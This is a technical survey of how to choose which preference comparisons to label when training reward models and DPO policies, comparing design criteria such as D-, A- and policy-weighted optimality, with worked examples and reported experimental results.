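Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules. Two were D-optimal: one counted only the information in the new batch, and the other also counted the information from earlier labels. They preferred D-optimality to A-optimality because it doesn't require inverting the information matrix, and to G-optimality because it doesn't require a list of responses to predict. The other rules included uncertainty sampling, choosing pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, maximizing the determinant without the p(1 − p) factor, BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch, and coreset selection, which looks for a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.

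The experiments used embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, and two public Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. Each round sampled 500 prompts, which give 22,500 possible pairs, and used each rule to select a batch from a random 20,000 of them. Batches ranged from 125 to 1,000 pairs. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters.

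For each of 2,000 test prompts, Shen and colleagues had the trained model rank 500 responses and compared the ranking with the labelling model's. They also checked how good the top-ranked response was. Over five runs of each setting, the model learned faster with the two D-optimal rules than with the others, and its results varied less from run to run. The D-optimal rules also worked better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Doubling the number of candidate prompts or the width of the network made little difference. Shen and colleagues show the gains as learning curves and don't calculate how many labels were saved.

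A further experiment allowed comparisons across prompts, in which the rater judges which response better answers its own prompt. In most cases this improved learning for every rule, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. A likely reason is that ten responses to one prompt from the same model resemble one another, so many of their near ties are near-duplicates. Responses to different prompts usually differ in many features, so a near tie between them is more likely to be a trade-off pair.

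It's unclear whether people could compare responses to different prompts. The labelling model scores every response on one scale, so it can compare a recipe with a piece of legal advice as easily as two recipes. A person might have no common standard for judging them. Some of the information from comparisons across prompts also goes toward estimating the weights of features that depend only on the prompt. Those features cancel when both responses answer the same prompt, so their weights never affect which of the two is better.

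### The other methods, by criterion

Mukherjee and colleagues extend D-optimality from pairs to lists. A person ranks all K answers to a question, and the designer decides which questions to ask. Each list contributes the feature differences of all its pairs to the information matrix. The equivalence theorem still holds if the variances of those differences are summed within each list, so the D-optimal design also minimises the largest total variance of any list.

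In one example where uniform sampling fails, all lists but one are identical, and only the one that differs carries information about a certain feature. With 1,000 lists and 1,000 labels, uniform sampling would give that list about one label, while the D-optimal design would give it 500.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, borrow their goal from bandit problems, in which a learner tries options with unknown payoffs. They want to minimise simple regret, which is how far the response that the learned reward model ranks first falls short of the best available response, on the prompt where that shortfall is largest. Regret during labelling doesn't count, since nobody is harmed if a rater reads two bad answers. The designer therefore doesn't have to compare only good responses, and two excellent responses with nearly the same features would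 teach little anyway. Scheid and colleagues compute the whole design with Frank–Wolfe before buying any labels, and prove that no method can have a much lower worst-case regret.

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies D-optimality to the last layer of the policy in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO treats a response's reward as proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a reference model. If only the last layer varies, the reward gap between two responses is again linear in θ, plus a fixed amount that depends on the reference model, so the information matrix has its usual form. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every gap starts at zero and p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every pair in the first batch. Kveton and colleagues also use the method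 to pick a subset of data that raters have already labelled, for developers with limited computing power.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) uses V-optimality to learn one person's taste in images. The person sees four images at a time and picks a favourite. Each image is generated from a six-token prompt, and there are too many possible prompts to list. Schacht and colleagues therefore optimise four prompt-writing policies, adjusting how often each one uses each token at each position. Each Frank–Wolfe step is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the gradient of the criterion as the reward.

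GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user in tests of the method on ten visual styles. After 60 choices, the learned model predicted about 60% of new choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and further choices barely improved its accuracy. Models trained on randomly generated prompts did worse when they had less data.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D and G depend only on the width of the plausible range for a pair's gap. A range from 3 to 9 is wide but leaves the winner clear, while a range from −0.2 to 0.4 is narrow but includes zero, so the winner is in doubt. They therefore divide the standard error of each predicted gap by the size of the gap and minimise the largest ratio.

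In the four-pair example, suppose the length weight is 0.1 instead of 0, since the criterion is undefined at an exact tie. The best design then gives 98% of the labels to pair 3 and 2% to pair 2. Pair 1 gets none, though it is a near tie, because pair 2 can show whether raters favor or disfavor helpfulness with far fewer labels. The design suits a developer who needs the right winner for every pair. But it spends nearly all the labels on a pair whose better response wins 55% of the time, where picking the wrong winner would lose only 0.2 units of reward.

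| Method | What the designer chooses | Criterion | p(1 − p) | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Pairs | D | Kept | In batches |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Lists to rank | D, equivalent to G | Dropped | Before any labels |
| Scheid and colleagues | Pairs | D, equivalent to G | Dropped | Before any labels |
| Kveton and colleagues | Prompts with two responses | D | Kept | As labels arrive, or from old data |
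| Schacht and colleagues | Policies that write image prompts | V | Replaced by a constant | Before any labels, or in batches |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs | Largest ratio of standard error to gap | Kept | As labels arrive |
| Liu and colleagues | Pairs and raters | D | Kept | One at a time or in batches |

### Dropping the weight

Without the factor p(1 − p), the information matrix doesn't depend on θ, so a developer can request every label at once. Liu and colleagues object that the resulting design may not be optimal, because the information matrix under the Bradley–Terry model includes that factor.

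Dropping the factor gives the same D-optimal design as guessing that every weight is zero, which divides the labels between pairs 3 and 4. If the true θ is (1, 0), the helpfulness weight has a standard error of 0.47 after 100 labels, compared with 0.22 if pair 2 replaces pair 4. The design's D-efficiency is 46%, lower than the 55% from spreading labels evenly over all four pairs.

The loss from dropping the factor depends on how strongly raters care about helpfulness. If the helpfulness weight is below 0.66, pair 4 really is more informative than pair 2, and dropping the factor loses no efficiency. A designer who keeps the factor but computes it at the wrong θ can lose just as much efficiency. For example, if the true weight is 0.3 and the designer assumes 1, the chosen design also has a D-efficiency of 46%.

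Scheid and colleagues assume that θ and every response's feature vector have length at most 1. No gap can then exceed 2, which excludes pairs like pair 4 and keeps p(1 − p) between 0.105 and 0.25. The unweighted design's D-efficiency is therefore at least the ratio of those numbers, 42%. If gaps can reach 6, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 1%.

Schacht and colleagues justify the shortcut differently, by averaging each option's chance of being chosen over a prior that favours none of them, which gives 1/K for K options. For two options, the average of p is therefore one half. But the expected information depends on the average of p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 minus the variance of p, and that variance is large when the two options differ greatly. With a prior centred on zero and a variance of 1 for each weight, the average of p(1 − p) for pair 4 is 0.064, so the shortcut overestimates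 the pair's expected information by a factor of about four.

### Choosing the rater as well

Some raters are more consistent than others, and a developer can often choose who sees which pair. Liu and colleagues give each rater a consistency β that multiplies the reward gap, so the predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap)). A rater with β = 0 answers at random. The information in an answer becomes

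β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ,

with p computed for that rater. At each step, their algorithm picks the combination of pair and rater that raises the determinant most. They prove that the most consistent rater isn't always the most informative one.

In the example, the information about the feature that differs is as follows.

| Pair | β = 0.4 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clear win) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
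| 3 (trade-off) | 0.16 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 (near-certain win) | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |

The careful rater is best used on the trade-off, and the careless rater on pair 4. An answer is most informative when β times the gap is about 2.4, for the same reason that a 92% win rate was best for a single rater. On pair 4, a careful rater picks the more helpful response practically every time, so the designer learns almost nothing from the answer. A careless rater gets it wrong 8% of the time, and the designer can estimate the size of the gap from how often those errors occur.

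The argument requires the designer to know β. Otherwise, an 8% error rate could equally mean that the rater is careless or that people value helpfulness less than the designer thought. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes ask non-lawyers about law. That follows if non-lawyers make the same judgements as lawyers with more random error, but not if they systematically prefer answers that sound confident.

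Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 20 raters and 10,000 candidate pairs, then on PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. For PRISM, they turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons and used each rule to select 5,000 labels. They sorted raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each group on each topic. They then used the resulting reward models to pick one of the two to four responses to each question. The table gives the average human score of the picked responses. The simulation column is for selection one label at a time, and converts the determinants they report into numbers of labels.

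| What the rule chooses | Simulation: labels needed for equal precision | PRISM, batches of 50 | PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 1.0 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Pair only, with p(1 − p) | 1.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pair only, without p(1 − p) | 2.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Rater only | 3.4 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Most uncertain prompts (APO) | 2.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Neither (random) | 8.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

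APO is the method that Das et al. (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, proposed.

In the simulation, a designer who left out p(1 − p) needed about 60% more labels for the same precision. Even the best method estimated the weights poorly. Its error after 1,000 labels was 1.25, while guessing zero for all five weights would have given an error of 1.12, since each true weight was 0.5 or −0.5.

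On PRISM, choosing pairs with the factor gave slightly lower scores than choosing them without it, and lower scores than random choice. On nine outside test sets at two batch sizes, the version with the factor was more accurate in only 7 of 18 comparisons. Choosing pairs and raters together gave the highest PRISM score at both batch sizes. Liu and colleagues report that its lead over every other method was statistically significant, but the lead over random choice was small. Batch size doesn't affect random choice, yet its two scores differ by 0.6 points, which suggests that differences of about this size in the table could be noise.

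Shen and colleagues found the opposite: their D-optimal rules, which include the factor, beat the determinant without it. They had 64 weights to estimate, and a reward model supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues had 3,072 weights, at most 5,000 labels and scores from real people, so their predicted win rates were probably much less accurate. They also chose each batch by scoring comparisons individually, which can select near copies. Less accurate predictions or the way batches were chosen could explain the difference, but neither study tested the two separately.

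### Estimating uncertainty for Bayesian criteria

Expected information gain and related criteria need many plausible values of θ rather than a single estimate. With a frozen network, a normal approximation around the fitted last layer provides these values with little computation, and maximising the gain then gives the D-optimality criterion again. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method was more stable than BatchBALD because it is simpler. Their method fits the lower layers to the data and treats them as known, whereas BatchBALD needs a prior over all of them.

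Ensembles cover the lower layers too. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) traces their use in neural reward models to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues that helped establish learning from human comparisons. Each member is a complete network that has to be retrained as labels arrive, so ensembles usually have only about five members. Dropout takes less computation because it imitates several networks by switching off random parts of one, but Zhou and Biyik cite evidence that it approximates the posterior poorly.

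Their own method starts by training the network briefly on a small set of labels, recording its parameters along the way, and extracting 200 directions that capture most of the change in those parameters. They keep a normal distribution over positions in that 200-dimensional space and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The designer can draw as many networks as needed from the distribution without training any of them separately.

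Zhou and Biyik compared their method with ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and a sampling method for the last layer. They tested on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots and mazes, with 60 simulated answers for each. Their method predicted new answers at least as well as the others and ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. Expected information gain was the only selection criterion with which all five methods did at least as well as they did with random questions. Ensemble disagreement and uncertainty sampling sometimes did worse than random selection.

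The reward models in these tests had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as language models. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in taste that a single reward function can't capture. When they trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies performed similarly whichever method was used, even though some methods had predicted people's answers better than others.

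## Criteria that aim at the trained policy

One reason to judge a selection of comparisons by the final policy is that the reward model is only a means of training that policy, and users see the policy's responses rather than the rewards.

Some reward errors never change those responses, so a label that corrects only such errors is wasted. If a reward model overrates every answer to a legal question by the same amount, the policy will still favour the same answers, because it only chooses among answers to one prompt. Similarly, an error in the weight the reward model gives to rhyme has no effect if the policy never writes in rhyme.

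A developer who plans to reuse the reward model, perhaps to filter data or train a different policy, can reject the first premise. The second premise depends on how many errors are harmless, which robotics researchers measured first.

### Regret in robotics

A robot that knows a person's weights plans the best path under those weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car and planned a path for each. Many different weights led to almost the same driving, so the errors in the paths clustered around a few values even though the errors in the weights were spread evenly.

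They therefore choose questions by regret. Given two weight vectors that both fit the answers so far, they plan the best path for each. If the path planned for one scores 12 under the other's weights, where lower is better and the best possible score is 10, the regret is the ratio, 1.2. They look for the two plausible vectors with the largest regret in both directions combined, and ask the person to choose between the two paths. Each option must be the best path for some plausible weight vector, a restriction that information gain does not impose. Bıyık adds that regret takes less computation, since the designer doesn't have to average over possible answers.

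Wilde and colleagues compared regret with the information-gain method from *Asking Easy Questions*, using ten questions and 200 simulated people per task.

- **Car with four weights:** information gain estimated the weights better, but the final paths were about equally good. Simulated people gave the correct answer 94% of the time with regret and 84% with information gain.
- **Car with extra features:** after eight questions, regret had brought the typical path error close to zero. Information gain stopped improving after six, and its median path cost 5% more than the best one.
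- **Delivery-style robot with 19 weights:** both methods estimated the weights equally badly. Regret still found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions, while information gain's average error was about 15% after eight.

The third task, with the 19-weight robot, is the best evidence for the premise, because poor estimates of the weights were good enough to plan with. It also shows a drawback of aiming at behaviour, which is that good behaviour in the training scenario may not carry over to new ones. For the two car tasks, Wilde and colleagues found that path errors in the training scenario predicted path errors in new scenarios well (correlations of 0.92 and 0.80), and much better than weight errors did (0.28 and 0.27). For the robot, neither predicted path errors in new scenarios. Most of its weights each applied to only one area of the map, so learning to plan one route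 gave little information about another.

Later work generalises the idea. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the designer lists policies that could be optimal and asks questions that help tell them apart. A state's reward doesn't affect which policy is best if all of them visit that state equally often. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify which rewards count as equivalent, for instance those that rank behaviours identically. This method outperformed information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a natural-language task.

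### The cost of a reward error

Language models differ from these robots because training doesn't pick one best response. It shifts probability among many, so a small error in a weight usually has a small effect instead of none. The effect can be calculated from the objective that RLHF training maximises,

J(π) = average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has drifted from π₀. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest J is

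π\*(response) ∝ π₀(response) · exp(reward/λ).

Solving this formula for the reward and substituting it into J gives the loss from using any other policy:

J(π\*) − J(π) = λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Now suppose that the estimated weights are wrong by a vector e. A policy trained to the optimum on them is π\* with each response's probability multiplied by exp(e·features/λ) and then rescaled. For small e, the divergence is half of (e/λ)ᵀC(e/λ), so

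loss ≈ eᵀCe / (2λ).

C is the covariance matrix of the features across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An error in a feature's weight matters a lot if the policy's responses vary a lot in that feature, and not at all if they don't vary in it.

Suppose the policy's answers to the same prompt have a variance of 0.25 in helpfulness and 4 in length, and the two features are uncorrelated. With λ = 1, setting the helpfulness weight to 1.3 instead of 1 lowers J by 0.011, while setting the length weight to 0.3 instead of 0 lowers it by 0.18, 16 times as much. If the features are normally distributed, the length error adds 120 words of no benefit to the average response.

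With N labels, the average of eeᵀ is roughly M⁻¹/N, so the expected loss is roughly

trace(CM⁻¹) / (2λN).

Minimising this is A-optimality with each variance weighted by how much the policy varies in that feature. It is also a form of V-optimality, which needs a list of comparisons to predict. The argument gives that list as pairs of responses the policy writes independently to the same prompt, because the average of xxᵀ over such pairs is 2C. As with V-optimality in general, the units of the features don't matter.

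For the four pairs, the designer minimises 0.25/(0.42a) + 4/(1 − a), where a is pair 2's share. The best split is about 28/72, compared with 61/39 under A-optimality.

| Criterion | Pair 2 / pair 3 | Labels needed for the same expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-weighted A | 28/72 | 100 |
| D | 50/50 | 120 |
| A | 61/39 | 145 |
| E | 70/30 | 187 |
| V, averaged over the four pairs | 83/17 | 316 |
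| G, over the same pairs | 96/4 | 1,176 |

D-optimality does fairly well here without using the policy. V and G do badly because their list includes pair 4, whose responses are 6 units apart in helpfulness. The policy would almost never produce such a pair, because its standard deviation in helpfulness is 0.5.

### Han and colleagues' bounds

In February 2026, Zhao and Jun still described a criterion aimed at the overall goal of RLHF as future work. Han and colleagues proposed one that June, for policies trained by DPO. Their criterion is

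trace(I(θ)Σ⁺).

I(θ) is the policy's Fisher information, which measures how much the policy's response probabilities change with each parameter. It equals C when the reward is linear in the features. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the chosen comparisons, and the superscript + means that the designer inverts Σ only in directions that comparisons can reveal.

They prove two bounds for large numbers of labels. With high probability, the DPO policy's loss is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. Conversely, if θ is drawn from a smooth prior, no method of estimating it from the same design can have an average loss below another constant times the average trace divided by the number of labels. The same quantity therefore controls what DPO achieves and what any method could achieve. (The printed proof gives the loss the wrong curvature away from the optimum, but for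 linear rewards a short correction leaves the bounds unchanged.)

The bounds rest on strong assumptions. Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the optimal policy exactly. Each prompt must also have, for every direction that matters, two possible responses that differ noticeably in that direction. The second requirement rules out pools of near-duplicates, but with linear rewards it also means each prompt must have more possible responses than there are directions to learn.

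The designer can't compute the trace at the true θ, so Han and colleagues use the starting model as the plug-in guess. This needs no labels, because a developer can estimate C by generating responses and recording their features. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the best one. The factor depends on how far the starting parameters are from the optimal ones, and they argue that the penalty on drift keeps this distance small.

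### What the constants hide

Σ omits the weight p(1 − p), which is part of the information in a rater's answer. Han and colleagues' proof replaces the weight with its largest possible value, 0.25, in the lower bound and with its smallest possible value in the upper bound. Both values then become part of the bounds' constants. If no reward gap exceeds 2, this step puts a factor of about 6 between the two constants. If gaps can reach 6, the factor is more than 10,000.

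The general proof, which covers neural networks, also multiplies the upper bound by the number of learnable directions divided by the permitted chance of failure. This factor is about 82,000 for 4,096 directions and a 5% chance of failure. The bound on average loss for linear rewards doesn't include it. The upper and lower bounds match in that both are proportional to the trace divided by the number of labels. They can't establish which of two designs is better when the designs' traces differ by less than the bounds' constants do.

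In an example with four pairs, the criterion without p(1 − p) assigns 92% of the labels to pair 3 and 8% to pair 4, whose outcome is nearly certain. At θ = (1, 0), that design needs about 530 labels to match 100 labels under the 28/72 split.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also judge their method by the final policy, for tasks in which people compare whole sequences of actions. They make a similar simplification, leaving p(1 − p) out of the design matrix so that they can update the matrix and its inverse with little computation after each comparison. The omitted weight still affects their regret bound, which includes the square root of the largest possible 1/(p(1 − p)). That square root is about 20 if gaps can reach 6.

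Omitting the weight does not change the plug-in design for the first batch of labels in DPO, because every pair is then a predicted tie. The omission matters once the designer has evidence that some gaps are large.

### Experiments with the criterion

Han and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the true reward. In one, a policy was a list of probabilities over items, and the items' rewards were close together. In the other, the reward was linear in features of the prompt and response. They compared the design computed at the true θ with the plug-in design, with choosing pairs uniformly at random, and with sampling both responses from the starting model.

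The plug-in design did almost as well as the one computed at the true θ, and both beat the other two rules. This is weaker evidence for the plug-in guess than it looks, because Σ doesn't depend on θ when rewards are linear, so the two designs could differ only through I(θ). The "true θ" design also left out p(1 − p), which should have mattered little where rewards were close together.

Drawing responses by their probability did worst, and in the first simulation it hardly improved with more labels. This rule probably fails where a policy-weighted criterion succeeds because raters rarely see improbable responses, so the rewards of those responses stay badly estimated and training can promote the wrong ones. The policy's probabilities determine which errors do the most harm, but the pairs that best correct those errors need not be the ones the policy produces most often.

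The tests on language models used real networks, so the theory held only approximately. To estimate I(θ), Han and colleagues took the network's last internal state as the features and fitted a linear model to the log-probabilities of the candidate responses. They converted the fitted values into probabilities and used these to weight the candidates when computing the covariance of the features. The IMDb candidates were already sampled from the starting model, so weighting them by probability counts the likely responses twice if the result is taken as an estimate of that model's variation.

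| | IMDb, choosing prompts | IMDb, choosing responses | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2-large | GPT-2-large | Pythia-2.8B |
| Pool | 1,000 prompts, one pair each | 175 prompts, 28 pairs each | 160,800 pairs |
| Labels used | 175 | 175, one per prompt | 80,400 or 96,480 |
| Baseline | First 175 pairs | First two responses to each prompt | First pairs in the pool, up to the budget |
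| Measure | Positive sentiment against drift | Positive sentiment against drift | Win rate judged by GPT-4.1 |

The IMDb task was to write positive film reviews, and a classifier scored their sentiment. The designed selections gave a better trade-off between sentiment and drift, averaged over 30 runs for choosing prompts and 80 for choosing responses. For Anthropic HH, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the two budgets were 50% and 60% of the pool. GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's responses with the ones human raters had preferred in the dataset. Models trained on the designed selections won more often at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures.

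The HH result is notable because the budgets were so large. When each training set contains half the pool, about half the pairs in one will also be in the other by chance, so the two policies were trained on much of the same data.

But the language-model tests used only arbitrary sets of pairs as baselines, not rival designs such as D-optimality, ordinary A-optimality or uncertainty sampling. The results are evidence that careful selection beats arbitrary selection, but they don't isolate the benefit of weighting by the policy. A direct test would replace I(θ) with the identity matrix and keep everything else the same. In the four-pair example, D-optimality needed only 20% more labels than the policy-weighted design, and a test against arbitrary pairs can't detect such a difference.

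### Changing the responses instead

A developer can also pursue the same goal when generating responses. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mismatch between two gradients. The gradient of J depends on the errors in the estimated reward gaps, while the gradient of the preference loss depends on the errors in the estimated win rates. When the error in a reward gap is small, the resulting error in the win rate is about p(1 − p) times as large.

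PILAF cancels this factor by showing raters large-gap pairs more often. Part of the time, it draws both responses from the current policy π, as developers usually do. Otherwise, it draws one response from each of two altered policies:

π⁺ ∝ π · exp(r) and π⁻ ∝ π · exp(−r),

where r is the reward that DPO infers from how far π has moved from the starting model. In their experiments λ was 0.1, so π⁻ goes a tenth of the way back towards the starting model and π⁺ goes a tenth further away from it.

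The mixture works because 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + exp(gap) + exp(−gap). Ordinary sampling supplies the constant term, and the altered policies supply the two exponentials. With the right mixing proportions, each pair's frequency is proportional to its usual frequency divided by p(1 − p). The preference gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of J, apart from a second-order error. The practical version mixes the two kinds of pair in equal parts.

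When the current policy is close to the optimum, cancelling p(1 − p) also makes the information matrix proportional to C, so labels give the most information about the features in which the policy varies most. Feng and colleagues call the scheme optimal, but their theorem bounds its loss and does not rule out a better scheme. In the four-pair pool, making information proportional to the policy's variance gives a 13/87 split, which needs 20% more labels than a 28/72 split.

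They tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B, with an existing reward model in place of human raters. The table gives the final value of J, where less negative is better.

| How the two responses are generated | Second round of labelling | New labels at every training step |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring of eight, by the policy's own inferred reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
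| One from the current policy, one from the starting model | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the second-round test, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. That saves labels and computing time, though each pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate. The labelling model followed Bradley–Terry exactly and also scored the final policies, so Feng and colleagues' results don't show how well PILAF would work with human raters.

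Before the first labels arrive, PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling, because the current policy is still the starting model and so r is zero for every response. Han and colleagues' design can already choose among the responses at that point. A developer could use their design for the first batch and PILAF for later ones, but neither paper tests the combination.

### When training moves the policy

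The main objection to weighting by the policy is that training will change the policy on which the designer measures C. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses flatter the user and raters are indifferent to flattery. As a yes-or-no feature, flattery has a variance of only 0.0099, so the criterion assigns few labels to it.

Now suppose that the reward model overrates flattery by 0.5 because it has too few labels. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering response by exp(5), or about 148, and 60% of responses then flatter the user. The quadratic formula predicts a loss of 0.012 units of J. The actual loss is 0.21, about 17 times as large, because the formula is accurate only when errors are small compared with λ.

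Han and colleagues' guarantee for the plug-in design accounts for such movement only through a constant that grows with the distance between the starting and optimal parameters. That distance is proportional to 1/λ, so the guarantee weakens as a developer lowers the penalty λ to let training change the model more.

This objection doesn't justify treating every weight equally. The developer can re-estimate C from the current policy after each round of training, which requires no new labels unless the estimate shows a problem. By then, though, the policy may already have learned the unwanted behavior. With only one round, the designer can set a minimum variance for features that training might amplify. For flattery, a minimum of 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no feature can have, would assume that half the responses might come to contain it. Since a feature's share of the labels rises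 with the square root of its variance, the ratio of flattery labels to labels for other features would increase about fivefold. That would reduce the error from having too few labels, but not any error caused by raters liking flattery.

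## When the starting guess is wrong

Suppose raters do follow the Bradley–Terry model, so some value of θ describes them correctly, but the designer's plug-in guess is a different one.

In the four-pair example, the guess was (1, 0), meaning that raters are indifferent to length. If the true θ is (1, 1.5), pair 3 has a reward gap of 3 instead of 0. The longer response then wins 95% of the time, so each label gives 0.18 units of information about length instead of 1.0. Pair 2 still gives 0.42 units about helpfulness because its responses are equally long.

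| Criterion | Pair 2 / pair 3, planned at (1, 0) | Best split at (1, 1.5) | Efficiency of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50/50 | 50/50 | 100% |
| Policy-weighted A | 28/72 | 14/86 | 91% |
| A | 61/39 | 40/60 | 84% |
| E | 70/30 | 30/70 | 42% |

The A-optimal plan needs 19% more labels than a plan made with the right θ. The E-optimal plan needs even more because it gives most of the labels to the pair that looks less informative under the guess, which is actually the more informative one. The D-optimal plan needs no extra labels here because it splits the labels evenly between two pairs, regardless of how informative each one is. It can still need many extra labels when a wrong guess makes it choose the wrong pairs.

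The standard error exceeds the designer's forecast by more than these efficiencies suggest. The designer predicted that the A-optimal plan would give a standard error of 0.16 on the length weight after 100 labels, but it gives 0.38. Even the best possible split would have given 0.30, so most of the gap comes from pair 3 being less informative than expected.

### When every rater agrees

Guessing the weight too low is worse than guessing it too high. Suppose a designer wants to measure one weight and can choose how much the two responses differ. Information peaks at a gap of 2.4, so the designer picks the difference that would produce this gap if the guess were right.

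| Guess at the weight | Actual gap | Win rate of better response | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times too high | 0.6 | 65% | 19% |
| Twice too high | 1.2 | 77% | 58% |
| Correct | 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| Half the true value | 4.8 | 99.2% | 42% |
| A quarter of the true value | 9.6 | 99.99% | 1.4% |

If the guessed weights are too high, the design pairs responses that are too similar, and the information from a comparison falls with the square of the gap between them. A guess that is too low leads to pairs where the rater's answer is too predictable, and the information falls exponentially as the gap grows. Setting every weight to zero is the lowest possible guess, although it may look neutral.

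Suppose the designer guesses (0.3, 0) and the truth is (1, 3). The D-optimal plan for that guess splits the labels between pairs 3 and 4, whose win rates would be 50% and 86% if the guess were right. The true gap is 6 for both pairs, so with 100 labels there is a 78% chance that the rater picks the better response every time.

If the more helpful response always wins, the designer has no usable estimate of the helpfulness weight. A weight of 10 fits the answers better than a weight of 5, and 20 fits better still, so the likelihood has no peak and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, note the same problem when an item in a ranking wins or loses all its comparisons. In one exercise they reanalysed, this happened to eight of 150 essays.

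Software usually stops at some large number instead of reporting infinity, and that number can spoil the next batch too. If it stops at 10 when the true weight is 1, the designer will look for pairs of responses that differ by only 0.24. Such pairs are nearly duplicates, and their labels give 3% of the available information.

### Designs that depend on the scores

Graßhoff and Schwabe show in *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the true parameters. This happens even with three competitors, A, B and C. There are three possible pairings, and only two weights to estimate because only differences between scores matter.

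If the scores are equal, the D-optimal design gives each pairing a third of the labels. Now spread the scores out evenly, with B in the middle. By the equivalence theorem, the A–C pairing should get no labels once

1/v(A,C) ≥ 1/v(A,B) + 1/v(B,C),

where v is p(1 − p) for that pairing. This happens when neighbours are more than 1.06 apart, a win rate of 74%. Beyond that point the designer should compare only neighbours, which requires knowing who the neighbours are.

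| True scores | Equal thirds | Half A–B, half B–C |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 100% | 87% |
| 2 apart, B in the middle | 77% | 100% |
| 2 apart, A in the middle | 77% | 41% |

*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that, for any number of competitors, the pairings in a D-optimal design form a single chain whenever the design uses as few pairings as possible.

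Splitting the labels equally among the three pairings keeps at least 67% of the achievable D-efficiency, whatever the scores. In a D-optimal design for k weights, no comparison gets more than 1/k of the labels, so spreading labels evenly over m comparisons keeps at least k/m of the achievable D-efficiency. This guarantee is useful with two weights and three pairings, but it drops to 0.3% with 64 weights and a pool of 20,000 pairs, so a developer choosing from a large pool needs some other protection against a wrong starting guess.

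### What protection costs

Suppose the designer knows that raters are indifferent to length but is unsure whether the helpfulness weight is 1 or 0.3. Pair 2 is the better helpfulness pair if the weight is 1, and pair 4 is better if it is 0.3. The table gives the D-efficiency of several plans for a budget of 200 labels.

| Plan | If the weight is 1 | If the weight is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a guess of 1 | 100% | 46% |
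| Trust it, but choose 10% of comparisons at random | 96% | 49% |
| Average over a prior that gives 1 an 80% chance | 98% | 49% |
| Maximise the lower of the two efficiencies | 78% | 78% |
| Test both pairs first, then choose | about 94% | about 91% |

Averaging over a prior loses little when the favoured value is right, but it protects only against values the designer considers reasonably likely. If the designer is 80% sure the value is 1, the best average comes from giving pair 4 only 4% of the helpfulness labels. If the designer thought the two values equally likely, they would split those labels about evenly and get 78% whichever value is true.

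The fourth plan, which Graßhoff and Schwabe call maximin efficient, guarantees that 78% efficiency without needing any probabilities, but it needs 29% more labels if the original guess was right. Comparing efficiencies rather than variances is important here because the variance of the helpfulness weight is always larger when the weight is 1, where the answers are more predictable. A designer who minimised the worst variance would therefore choose pair 2 and be left with 46% efficiency again.

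The last plan uses 20 of the 100 helpfulness labels for a first batch, ten on each pair, then puts the remaining 80 on whichever pair those answers indicate. This choice is right 96% of the time if the weight is 1 and 89% if it is 0.3. The plan does so well partly because there are only two candidate values, and it requires a second round of labelling.

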